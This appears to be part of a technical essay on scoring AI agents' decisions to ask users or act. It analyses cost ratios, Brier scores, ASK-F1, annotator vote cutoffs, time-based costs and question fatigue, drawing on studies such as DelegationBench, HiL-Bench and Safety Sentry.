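Majority labels penalize going against a 2–1 vote as much as going against a unanimous one. Using ask shares instead requires the averages of *h*, *q* and their product over the scenarios. Pochampally publishes the first two. The third can be partly recovered by expanding the square, as before, in the Brier scores for acting against everything else. The remaining uncertainty is how much each model's choice between acting and not acting varied from run to run, which the published consistency figures limit. Always acting then has the lowest penalty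 below a ratio of somewhere between 0.25 and 0.28, and always asking has the lowest above a ratio of somewhere between 2.5 and 3.2, which agrees well with the figures from majority labels. The crossing point between the two Gemini models could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5. To settle it, an evaluator would need the votes and decisions on each scenario, which Pochampally has released.

### The mix of cases

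These break-even ratios depend on how many scenarios call for a question. More than half of DelegationBench's do, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends measuring the error rates on the test cases and then weighting them by the proportions that the evaluator expects in deployment. Suppose people want a question before only one action in twenty. The cost becomes

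0.95 × needless-question rate + 0.05*r* × missed-question rate

All the break-even ratios then rise by a factor of 22. Always acting has the lowest total penalty up to a ratio of about 6, Gemini 3.6 Flash from there to about 20, and Flash-Lite from there to about 67. An agent that always asks looks good on the benchmark at *r* = 5 but would be intolerable here, because 19 of every 20 questions would be needless.

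This calculation assumes that the models would make errors at the same rates on everyday actions. They would probably do better, since many of DelegationBench's scenarios are deliberately close to the line between acting and asking. Pochampally notes that the scenarios don't come from real deployments and can't show how often such situations arise. Still, the example shows that *r* alone doesn't determine the score. Ferrer points out that with two kinds of error there is only one free number, the cost ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two kinds of case. An evaluator who reports a cost ratio should therefore also report the proportions of the two kinds of case.

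### Normalized cost

An expected cost of 0.35 is hard to interpret by itself, because the possible range changes with *r*. Ferrer's solution is to divide it by the cost of the cheaper constant policy:

normalized cost = expected cost / min(cost of always asking, cost of always acting)

A perfect agent scores 0. An agent that scores above 1 is worse than one that gives the same response to everything. Ferrer notes that expected cost is standard in speaker verification and language recognition but rare elsewhere in machine learning.

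On DelegationBench with equal costs, every model scores below 1, but the range of ratios for which this holds is narrow for some:

| Model | Normalized cost at *r* = 1 | Beats both constant policies when *r* is between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.52 | 0.31 and 3.03 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.27 and 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.62 | 0.27 and 1.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.68 | 0.30 and 1.69 |
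| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.70 | 0.33 and 1.61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.71 | 0.37 and 1.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.73 | 0.34 and 1.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.37 and 1.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.88 | 0.45 and 1.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.94 | 0.54 and 1.09 |

(Qwen's figures are slightly flattering because the two error rates leave out some of its unusable outputs. Counting every disagreement with the majority would give it 0.81 at equal costs.)

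GPT-OSS-20B is worth using only if the two errors are penalized about equally. At a penalty ratio of 2, only the two Gemini models remain useful. Of the other eight, seven do worse than always asking by more than rounding error could explain, and Sonnet does slightly worse.

### Plotting cost when the ratio is unknown

Evaluators often can't agree on a single *r*, but they can plot each agent's total penalty over a range of ratios and see which agent has the lowest penalty in the part they consider plausible. Each agent's penalty is a straight line in *r* that starts at the penalty for its needless questions and rises more steeply the more questions it misses. Evaluators who agree only that *r* is between 1 and 2.5 can choose Flash-Lite without settling on an exact value.

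Because *r* has no upper limit, the plot is easier to draw against the threshold, *t* = 1/(1 + *r*), which runs from 0 to 1. The evaluator charges *t* for a needless question and 1 − *t* for a missed one. The ratio of the charges is still *r*, but they now add up to 1. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces such plots to work by Thompson and Brier on the value of forecasts. Machine-learning researchers later rediscovered them, and the versions now go by names such as cost curves and Murphy diagrams.

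### The Brier score as an average over thresholds

The Brier score involves *r* implicitly, even though the evaluator doesn't have to choose a value for it. When an agent states a probability, the score is an average of cost-weighted errors over every possible threshold.

Suppose an agent states a probability *p* that the user wants a question, and it asks whenever *p* is above the threshold *t*. If the user does want a question, the agent makes an error at every threshold above *p*, and pays 1 − *t* each time. Adding up these costs gives

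∫ from p to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − p)²/2

If the user wants the agent to act, the agent makes an error at every threshold below *p*, and pays *t* each time:

∫ from 0 to p of t dt = p²/2

Both results equal half the squared difference between the stated probability and the user's preference, which is 1 if the user wanted the question and 0 if not. The Brier score adds the squared differences for asking and acting. These are equal, so the Brier score is four times this average cost.

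The same holds when people disagree. If a share *h* wants a question, the average cost is

h(1 − p)²/2 + (1 − h)p²/2 = ½[(p − h)² + h(1 − h)]

The last term depends only on the votes, so ranking agents by their squared distance from the vote shares gives the same order as ranking them by their average penalty over all thresholds.

The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. Half of the thresholds are above 50%, where a needless question is penalized more than a missed one. Few people who worry about agents deleting files would give those thresholds any weight. A missed question is penalized more than nine times as heavily as a needless one at only a tenth of the thresholds.

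Flores and colleagues, who work on medical models, propose averaging only over a plausible range. They build on Schervish's result that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors like the one above. Their score is a variant of cross-entropy that averages over a bounded range of how common a condition might be. How common the condition is affects the best threshold in much the same way as the cost ratio does. Other researchers had proposed smoothly varying weights for the thresholds, but Flores and colleagues argue that an upper and a lower bound are more intuitive to set.

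Restricting the average to plausible thresholds can reverse the ranking. Suppose 90% of people want a question before one action, and 20% want one before another. Agent D forecasts 60% and 20%, while agent E forecasts 90% and 40%. E has the better Brier score, 0.04 compared with 0.09. But if the evaluator is sure that *r* is between 1 and 9, the threshold is between 10% and 50%, and D makes the right choice on both actions throughout that range. Its 60% forecast is inaccurate but still high enough to make it ask. E wrongly asks about the second action whenever the threshold is between 20% and 40%, so it has the higher average loss. Flores and colleagues argue more generally that a model's probabilities need to be accurate only around the thresholds that people will use.

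This interpretation doesn't apply to the Brier scores that Pochampally calculated from repeated runs. An agent that asks in 60% of its runs hasn't stated a probability to compare with a threshold, and it asks at the same rate whatever *r* is.

### The prices hidden in ASK-F1

Some benchmarks penalize both errors without stating a cost ratio. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which plants three to five obstacles in each task, does this with a score called ASK-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of obstacles that they resolved:

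ASK-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper describes asking too much as "just as costly as not asking enough," which suggests a cost ratio of 1. F1 also gives the two errors equal weight. According to Ferrer's analysis of F-scores, an F1 score falls short of 1 by the number of needless questions plus the number of missed ones, divided by a quantity that includes the number of questions the agent asked. The penalty for an error therefore depends on what else the agent has done.

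To see what this does, suppose each relevant question resolves a different obstacle. If *U* of the agent's *Q* questions are useful and the task has *B* obstacles, then

ASK-F1 = 2U/(Q + B)

An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five obstacles therefore scores 8/55, or 14.5%. Now suppose an agent considers one more question, which has a probability *s* of resolving another obstacle. On average, the numerator rises by 2*s* and the denominator by 1. The score improves if *s* is more than half the current score. Setting this equal to the ask threshold gives

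1/(1 + r) = F1/2, so r = 2/F1 − 1

The implied cost ratio *r* is 1 only for an agent with a perfect score. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ASK-F1 in the paper, 57.5%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the worst, 22.3%. Opus would have improved its score by asking any extra question with more than a 29% chance of helping, which corresponds to *r* ≈ 2.5. For GPT-5.3-Codex, an 11% chance would have been enough, or *r* ≈ 8. The lower an agent's score, the more ASK-F1 encourages it to ask. If a developer trains an agent on ASK-F1, the cost ratio therefore changes as the agent improves.

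F1 also leaves out cases where the agent rightly acts without asking. On DelegationBench's majority labels, always asking would get an F1 of 0.70 for detecting the scenarios that need an intervention. That is higher than the F1 of seven of the ten models, although all ten have a lower expected cost than always asking when the two errors are weighted equally. This happens because, as Ferrer points out, when two systems have the same expected cost, F1 is higher for the one that predicts the class of interest more often. HiL-Bench limits this problem because an agent can ask any number of questions on a task, and each irrelevant one lowers precision. A benchmark with one choice per case would lack that protection if it used the same score.

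### Discounting success for each question

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, charge for questions in a different setting. A simulated robot has to find a particular object, such as one of several laptops in a house, and can ask for help along the way. If it fails, it scores zero. If it succeeds, its score is

exp(−sum of the penalties for its questions)

The penalty depends on the type of question:

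| Question about | Penalty | Score after one such question and success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a visible object is the target | 0.103 | 0.90 |
| The room or region | 0.162 | 0.85 |
| The target's appearance | 0.182 | 0.83 |
| The direction or route | 0.240 | 0.79 |

Zhao and colleagues penalize each type of question according to how informative the corresponding type of cue was in collections of human navigation instructions, as rated by a small language model. Their score is meant to show how well the robot finds things by itself, so it deducts more for more helpful answers. The penalties don't measure the user's trouble, and a user might find "Should I go left or right?" no more annoying than "Is this the one?" Varying the penalty by question type is still sensible, and an evaluator of ask-or-act decisions might likewise deduct less for a quick yes-or-no question than for one that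 makes the user look something up.

We can't derive a value of *r* from this score, because it penalizes needed and needless questions equally and penalizes a missed question only if the robot then fails. The nearest equivalent measures the penalty for unconfirmed errors rather than missed questions, by comparing a failure, which loses the whole point, with the first question in an otherwise successful attempt. By that measure, a failure is about 5 times as bad as a question about the route and 10 times as bad as a request for confirmation.

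The effective penalty for a question also depends on how likely the robot is to succeed. A question about the route is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of success by more than e^0.24, or 1.27. A robot with a 10% chance needs an improvement of less than three percentage points, while one with a 50% chance needs almost 14. A robot with an 80% chance should never ask, because even raising that chance to 100% wouldn't offset the penalty. A robot that is going to fail anyway receives no penalty, however many questions it asks. This may be acceptable for a search task, but an evaluator who wants to protect users from pointless questions should penalize them in failed attempts too.

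### Questions that can't change the outcome

A high risk of error isn't enough to justify a question, because the answer also has to help. Let *e* be the probability that asking prevents an error that would otherwise happen. The agent should ask when

p·e·L > k

Suppose an error is as bad as 50 questions and has a 10% chance of happening. If the user's answer would always prevent it (*e* = 1), asking one question avoids an average harm equal to 5 questions. If the answer would prevent only one error in a hundred (*e* = 0.01), asking avoids harm equal to 0.05 questions and isn't worth it. When the agent can't tell which of two files called final_report.pdf to move, *e* is close to 1, because the user knows the answer. It may be close to 0 when the agent asks whether a software update will break something and the user has no idea.

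Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters, using handovers to an expert instead of questions to a user. They replayed agents' attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulator up to a chosen point, then separately tried continuing, handing over to the expert and quitting. When a monitor estimated the risk of failure at above 70%, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The risk score couldn't separate the cases the expert could rescue from those already lost. Improving the score's calibration didn't help, because that changes the scores but not the ranking of the cases.

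Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over did help. With everything else unchanged, the average loss compared with the best option fell from 0.513 to 0.094. In a further test on 300 new tasks, a stronger model took over instead of a perfect expert. A controller trained on the results of handovers handed over in 35% of attempts and succeeded in 45%, while one that relied on the risk of failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%. The benefit was small on two sets of reasoning problems, so it depends on how much the value of help varies.

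For a question to prevent harm, the agent also has to respect the answer. Pochampally tested this in a separate study where the agent had a standing policy, asked for permission and was refused. In 268 such episodes with models from five families, the agent never took the refused action. A question from such an agent is valuable whenever the user can recognize a bad action and makes the effort to refuse it.

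The annotators' votes don't measure *e*. Someone may want an agent to ask before it updates their software, even though they would say yes every time, because it is their computer. An evaluator who charges by ask share would count the question as wanted, while one who charges only for unconfirmed errors would count it as a waste of the user's time.

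## Setting the costs and the threshold from people's judgments

The cost ratio affects which model does best on DelegationBench and whether any model beats an agent that always asks. An evaluator who simply picks a ratio therefore decides much of the result. To base the ratio on other people's judgments, the evaluator can set a cutoff on the votes, have people state or show what each error costs them, or infer the costs from how users behave.

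### Cutoffs on votes

A rule such as "ask if at least two of ten annotators would" doesn't mention a cost ratio, but it implies one. Suppose there are *n* annotators and the agent should ask if at least *m* of them want a question. This is the cheapest rule when the ask threshold, 1/(1 + r), lies between (m − 1)/n and m/n, which means that *r* is between

(n − m)/m and (n − m + 1)/(m − 1)

When *m* is 1, there is no upper limit.

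| Ask if at least | Of 3 annotators | Of 10 annotators | Of 20 annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 wants a question | *r* above 2 | *r* above 9 | *r* above 19 |
| 2 want a question | 0.5 to 2 | 4 to 9 | 9 to 19 |
| 3 want a question | below 0.5 | 2.3 to 4 | 5.7 to 9 |

With three annotators, the best decision on a case changes only at *r* = 1/2 and *r* = 2, so someone who thinks a missed question is three times as bad as a needless one would use the same rule as someone who thinks it is 300 times as bad.

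The rule is also unreliable with small panels. If *r* is 5, the agent should ask when more than 16.7% of people want a question, which means at least one vote out of three or two out of ten. When 30% of the population wants a question, 34% of three-person panels would wrongly lead the agent to act, compared with 15% of ten-person panels. When only 10% want one, about a quarter of panels of either size would wrongly lead it to ask.

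An evaluator can also choose the cutoff by comparing the votes with a more trusted set of labels. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) did this for a collection of skin-disease photographs. Medical crowd workers cast 496,377 yes-or-no votes on whether images were off-topic, duplicated or wrongly labelled. A statistical model that accounted for each worker's skill turned the votes into probabilities. For each kind of problem, three dermatologists then judged 400 samples spread evenly over the range of probabilities. The researchers set a separate cutoff for each problem, at the probability where the dermatologists' positive labels began to increase, instead of using 0.5 throughout.

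For ask-or-act decisions, the evaluator could show a sample of scenarios to people who will use the agent, then choose the cutoff on the annotators' votes that best matches what those users want. This would correct for annotators who are more or less cautious than users. But the best cutoff depends on how the evaluator weighs asking when users want the agent to act against acting when they want it to ask, so the evaluator still needs a cost ratio. The trusted labels may also be unreliable. The dermatologists agreed closely about duplicates (Krippendorff's alpha of about .91) but much less about wrong labels (about .42).

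### Costs measured in time

Time is a convenient unit because an evaluator can measure both the question and the repair in seconds. If a user needs 10 seconds to answer a question and 40 seconds to restore a file from the Trash, the error takes four times as much of the user's time as the question. The agent should then ask when its chance of being wrong is above 25%.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) used measured times to decide when an agent should pause during a long task. They first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end. Participants usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the agent's steps to find the first error. They told the agent how to fix it, then waited while it redid the work from that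 point.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model. Each step succeeds with some probability, and once a step fails, every later step is wrong too. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If every step takes equally long, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error)·V(j) + Σ P(first error at m)·[(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)g + V(m − 1)]

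The sum runs over every step *m* from i + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time for the check, *d* the time to inspect one step for an error, *f* the time to explain the correction, and *g* the time for the agent to redo a step. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *j*. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimize the total. *f* can be left out, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the checks happen.

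A check is worthwhile when the time it is expected to save exceeds the time it takes. In the study's shopping task, each step failed 12.5% of the time and took 20 seconds to redo. If a check after one step took 10 seconds, it would be worthwhile when catching an error there saved more than 10/0.125 = 80 seconds, the time needed to redo four steps.

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly. A separate pilot with ten people supplied the checking and inspection times, which the researchers updated during the main study. The agents were simulated, so their speed and errors were under the researchers' control:

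| Task | Steps | Success rate per step | Time to redo a step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 20 s | 17.4% (48 s) |
| Editing images | 12 | 91% | 10 s | 7.5% (17 s) |
| Playing the cooking game Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 10 s | 15.6% (49 s) |

Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred checking only at the end, and two had no preference.

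The average saving probably overstates what users would gain in practice, because the agent made an error in all the paired trials. At the success rates in the table, it would complete 31% to 34% of tasks without error, and the extra checks would waste time on those. Participants had one trial without an error, but only so that they wouldn't always expect one.

Measuring costs only in time also leaves out much of the harm an agent can do. The model assumes the agent can redo any step, so it doesn't account for a permanently deleted file or an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding other costs and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Participants' preferences didn't always follow the time costs, either. They wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as shopping, even though agents often failed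 at them.

### Costs that people state

An evaluator could ask people directly, "How many needless questions would you put up with to avoid one mistake like this?" An answer of 20 means the mistake is as bad as 20 needless questions, which gives an ask threshold of 5%. People's answers can account for distress or embarrassment as well as lost time, and the evaluator can ask separately about mistakes that affect a thumbnail and mistakes that affect a thesis.

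Some people will refuse to give a number. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to coding agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, 56.1% said they would never grant administrator access, and 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete files. Taken literally, "never" means that no number of questions would be too many to prevent the action. If the evaluator averages the stated costs, a single such answer makes the average infinite.

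It is probably better to treat these answers as a separate rule that the agent always asks before certain actions, and to use cost ratios for everything else. But people may not keep to their stated rules. Someone who says "never" in a survey may click "allow" when a deadline is close.

### Costs inferred from behavior

Using people's behavior avoids asking them hypothetical questions, but the evaluator has to interpret that behavior. *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was an early large-scale attempt, using requests to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The goal was for Alexa to ask only when a question would help. When a request could be for "15 minutes" or "50 minutes", for example, a question is useful only if Alexa's first guess is wrong. Developers had usually set confidence thresholds for this decision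 by hand, with different thresholds for speech recognition and for the interpretation of the request.

Kim and colleagues instead took their labels from an existing model that estimated user satisfaction from the request, the response and what the user said next. They labelled an ambiguous request as needing a question if the user seemed dissatisfied with the response. About 23% of ambiguous requests got this label. In the test data, the share was about 11% when the assistant could not clearly choose between two possible intentions, and about 61% when the request appeared to have been cut off. One confidence threshold for every kind of ambiguity would therefore have worked badly. Always asking had the lowest F1 score of the policies they compared, around 37%, because most of its questions were unnecessary.

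These labels estimate how often acting without asking goes wrong. They don't show how serious the errors are or how annoying a question would have been, since the researchers assumed that the logs contained no clarifying questions. They also assumed that a question would have fixed the problem, but a user might be unhappy with a song that the assistant had correctly identified.

Corrections have similar limits. When a user undoes an action, the evaluator learns that the action was wrong and perhaps how long it took to fix, but learns nothing about errors the user never noticed. In Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though they were supposed to be checking.

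Approvals are even harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. People may want to be asked even when they will say yes, so this doesn't mean that 93% of the questions were needless. An approval also doesn't show that the user thought the action was safe. Only 47.7% of the survey's respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

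### Counting the costs twice

Votes on whether an agent should ask already include people's views about costs. Suppose everyone agrees that an action has a 10% chance of being wrong. Half the annotators think an error would be as bad as 20 questions, so they want a question whenever the risk is above 5%. The other half think it would be as bad as five questions, so they want one only when the risk is above 20%. The ask share is then 50%, which is the proportion of annotators whose threshold is below 10%, not the chance that the action is wrong.

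An evaluator who treats the 50% as the risk and then multiplies it by the cost of an error counts the costs twice. On average, these annotators think an error is as bad as 12.5 questions. The table shows what happens at different levels of risk, with harm measured in questions:

| Actual risk | Ask share | Average harm if the agent acts | Cheaper choice | Harm if the ask share is mistaken for the risk |
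| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 0% | 0.50 | act | 0 |
| 6% | 50% | 0.75 | act | 6.25 |
| 10% | 50% | 1.25 | ask | 6.25 |
| 19% | 50% | 2.38 | ask | 6.25 |
| 25% | 100% | 3.13 | ask | 12.5 |

At a risk of 10%, the mistake makes acting look five times as harmful as it is, but the agent should ask anyway. At 6%, the mistake leads to the wrong decision, because acting would do less harm on average than asking one question, but the evaluator estimates that it would do more than six times as much. The ask share is also the same at 6% and 19%, although 19% is about three times the risk.

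The annotators may also disagree about the risk itself. If the three students who voted on DelegationBench had seen the same risks and each had used one fixed threshold, a more cautious student would have held back in every scenario where a less cautious one did. By Pochampally's counts, the students held back in 80, 83 and 95 scenarios, so the three pairs of students would have disagreed on 3, 12 and 15. They actually disagreed on 31, 34 and 41. Fixed thresholds would produce only 30 of the 106 disagreements. The rest must come from different views of the risk, thresholds that vary with the type of action, or mistakes.

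### When the ask share can be used directly

An evaluator who only wants to know how often an agent does what people want can use the ask share as it is. The annotators have already weighed the risk of an error against the bother of a question, so the evaluator just needs to count how many of them would have chosen differently from the agent.

The evaluator can also apply a cost ratio *r* to the ask share *h*, so that the agent should ask when *h* > 1/(1 + *r*), provided that *r* compares how much worse off each group is when the agent overrides it. At a risk of 10%, a cautious user expects harm worth 2 questions if the agent acts, so not being asked leaves them worse off by 2 − 1 = 1. A relaxed user expects harm worth 0.5 questions, so being asked leaves them worse off by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The correct *r* is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, rather than 20, 5 or 12.5. The ask share exceeds the resulting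 threshold of one-third, so the agent should ask.

At a risk of 6%, the same calculation gives 0.2 for the cautious user and 0.7 for the relaxed one. That makes *r* about 0.29 and the threshold 78%, so the agent should now act. Using a single value of *r* for every case is therefore only an approximation, even when the people and their attitudes to errors stay the same.

The evaluator can't use the ask share as the probability of error, but could estimate that probability by asking people, "If you had given this instruction, would you be unhappy with what the agent did?" If 10% of a representative group say yes, the chance that a random user would find the action wrong is about 10%. The evaluator can multiply this by the cost of an error without counting anything twice, because nobody had to decide whether the risk justified a question.

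### Collecting the risk and the cost separately

Where possible, an evaluator should ask for three things:

- The risk: "Out of 100 people who gave this instruction, how many would be unhappy with the result?"
- The cost: "How many needless questions would you put up with to avoid one such mistake?"
- The preference: "Would you want to be asked?"

The first two answers imply a decision, and the third checks them. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and the cost at 20 questions should want to be asked. If many people's preferences don't match their numbers, they may have misunderstood the questions or care about something else, such as being consulted about their own computer.

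People's estimates of rare risks can be badly wrong, and averaging doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyzes an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting makes the more common answer even more common. If each person independently has a probability *s* of being right, a majority of three is right with probability s³ + 3s²(1 − s), which is less than *s* whenever *s* is below one half.

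They then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform also mixed in images with known answers and gave feedback on them. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some participants and in 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

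Feedback with equal numbers of each kind reduced misses but increased false alarms. With 20% feedback, groups of nine missed about 28% of cancerous cells when they answered yes or no, and fewer when they gave probabilities.

The researchers also tried correcting the probabilities, by fitting a formula to the images with known answers:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

Here *p* is the original probability and *f* is the corrected one. Changing α spreads the probabilities out or draws them together, and changing β moves them all up or down. Correcting each person's estimates before averaging made the results worse, and the groups missed more than half of the cancerous cells. The averages were too low. In one example that Epping and colleagues plotted, roughly 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Correcting the averages as well cut the misses to about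 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

When α is positive, the correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so applying it with a cutoff of 0.5 is equivalent to using a lower cutoff on the uncorrected averages. But only the corrected number can serve as a probability when the evaluator multiplies it by a cost.

An evaluator could do the same with estimates of an agent's risk if some cases had known outcomes, such as real users' reports of whether they were unhappy with the action. Rarity might matter here too, since most of an agent's everyday actions are harmless. The method suits the risk question but not "Would you want to be asked?", because a personal preference has no correct answer to calibrate against.

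### Crowd disagreement as a reason to abstain

Another approach uses crowd disagreement to decide when a model should abstain. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, applied it to detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model learned from majority labels, and a second model estimated how a crowd would divide over each text. The system abstained if the main model's probabilities were too far from this estimate.

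The researchers had first tried training the main model on soft labels from one to five annotators per text. This improved its probabilities only slightly, and it often remained very confident about texts that divided the annotators. They used datasets with more information for the separate estimate of the crowd. For hate speech, they trained a small model for each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 texts, then combined the predictions. For sentence pairs, they learned from ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item. On hate speech, their method performed about as well as existing ways of abstaining, and on sentence pairs it performed better.

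The distance alone would be a poor guide to when an agent should ask. Suppose an agent gives acting a probability of 55%, and 60% of people would want it to act. Because the two are close, the agent would act even though 40% of people object. Khurana and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding the entropy of the main model's probabilities to the distance, so that the system also abstains when the model is unsure. Someone still has to decide how large the total can get before the system abstains. The researchers tried many cutoffs and compared how many cases the system could answer at a given accuracy. That is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it doesn't show which cutoff users would prefer.

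### Where Safety Sentry's boundary comes from

In *Safety Sentry*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to review each action that an agent proposes and either execute it, ask the user or refuse. The boundaries between these choices come mostly from language models and the researchers' rules. Two language models labelled each action using a list of 14 situations. In five of these, the model should ask the user: a missing detail, unclear authority, an irreversible action with a large impact, an ambiguous target, and an unchecked assumption. The researchers settled disagreements and reviewed the whole test set, reporting 92% human agreement. They used no paid crowd workers and did not collect vote shares or costs from users.

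The reviewer executes an action if the probability it assigns to executing, relative to asking, is above a threshold that the operator can change. For their main results, Chen and colleagues chose 0.68, which minimized the sum of the over-ask and under-ask rates on the test set. A threshold of 0.65, which they chose without using the test set, gave similar results. At 0.68, the reviewer asked about 5.05% of the actions it should have executed and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about.

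Adding the two rates implicitly sets a cost ratio. Actions to execute made up 38.2% of the test set and actions to ask about made up 34.0%, so minimizing the sum of the rates is the same as minimizing the expected cost with *r* = 38.2/34.0, or about 1.1. This treats wrongly executing an action as hardly worse than asking a needless question. With the threshold of 0.68, the reviewer asks when the relative probability of asking is above 32%, which would imply a ratio of about 2 only if its probabilities were well calibrated.

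The same method gave thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database service and 0.38 for a ticketing service. These thresholds come from minimizing the same sum on each service, so they don't reflect anyone's judgment that a mistake with passwords is worse, although Chen and colleagues describe them as greater caution where the risk is higher. An operator who thinks mistakes with passwords are worse would still have to adjust the threshold.

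### Costs differ between people and tasks

One objection to all these methods is that there is no single cost ratio to find. Salerno and colleagues' survey supports this. About a fifth of respondents approved requests by default, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. And 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

An evaluator can handle differences between tasks by collecting separate costs for reversible and irreversible actions, or for private files and public posts. Differences between people are harder to handle, and they matter most when the agent must treat everyone alike. In that case, the evaluator can use the average cost, which minimizes total harm, but should also report how the scores change over the range of costs people gave.

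An agent that knows its user can do better. In the example with a 10% risk, asking everyone costs 1 per person. Asking only the cautious half and acting for the relaxed half lowers the average to 0.75, because acting has an expected cost of 0.5 for each relaxed user. Testing for this requires cases where the user's preferences change the right answer. Chen and colleagues built such cases by adding a short user profile that changed an action's correct label. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 72.5% of the actions without a profile but only 56.5% with one. Safety Sentry, which had trained on similar profiles, scored 88.4% without a profile and 87.0% with one. Language models wrote the profiles, so the test shows that a model can follow stated preferences, but not that those preferences are typical of real users.

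### Question fatigue

The cost of a question may also depend on how many the user has already answered. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something." In their survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. A tired user finds each question more annoying and is less likely to catch a bad action, so the question is also less useful.

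Both effects raise the threshold for asking. As before, the agent should ask when p·e·L > k, where *e* is the chance that the question prevents the error. Suppose an error is as bad as 20 ordinary questions. If a fresh user catches 90% of errors and finds each question as annoying as usual, the agent should ask when the risk of an error is above 1/(0.9 × 20), or 5.6%. If a tired user catches only 30% and finds each question twice as annoying, the threshold rises to 2/(0.3 × 20), or 33%. An agent that keeps using the 5.6% threshold with a tired user will ask many questions that annoy the user more than they help.

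Annotators who judge one scenario at a time can't take this into account. They might want a question in each of 20 scenarios but be exasperated by an agent that asked all 20 in a morning. An evaluator could instead show them a whole session and have them choose which questions to keep. Or the evaluator could limit how many questions the agent can ask per session and score the harm that remains. The best agent would then save its questions for the actions where p·e·L is largest, so its threshold would be higher in sessions with many risky actions.

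Asking more questions doesn't always make each one more burdensome. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the average check took 38% less time when there were more checks, because the user had fewer steps to review in each. 77% of participants disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after weeks of use.

Response times could also hide fatigue. Users answer faster when they stop reading the questions, so a measure based on time would make questions seem less burdensome just as they stop preventing errors. The evaluator therefore needs to measure *e* as well, for example by including in a simulated session some actions that the user ought to refuse. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of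 the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

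## Testing whether a good score means good judgment

An agent can score well against the votes at any cost ratio without judging the cases well. It might just react to alarming words, or it might judge actions carefully in a questionnaire but then carry them out without asking. An evaluator can check for both faults, and a few others, before trusting the score.

### A crude rule

Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that only looks for keywords. If a scenario contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, the rule asks for it. If one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction, the rule asks for permission. Otherwise it acts. The rule matches the students' majority answer on 69.1% of DelegationBench's scenarios, which is better than eight of the ten models, but its answer changes in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs.

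The rule does so well because the majority label rarely changes within a pair either. In the 44 pairs where both versions have a majority, the more serious versions have only three fewer majorities for acting than the milder ones. An agent that ignores the difference between the two versions therefore loses hardly any agreement.

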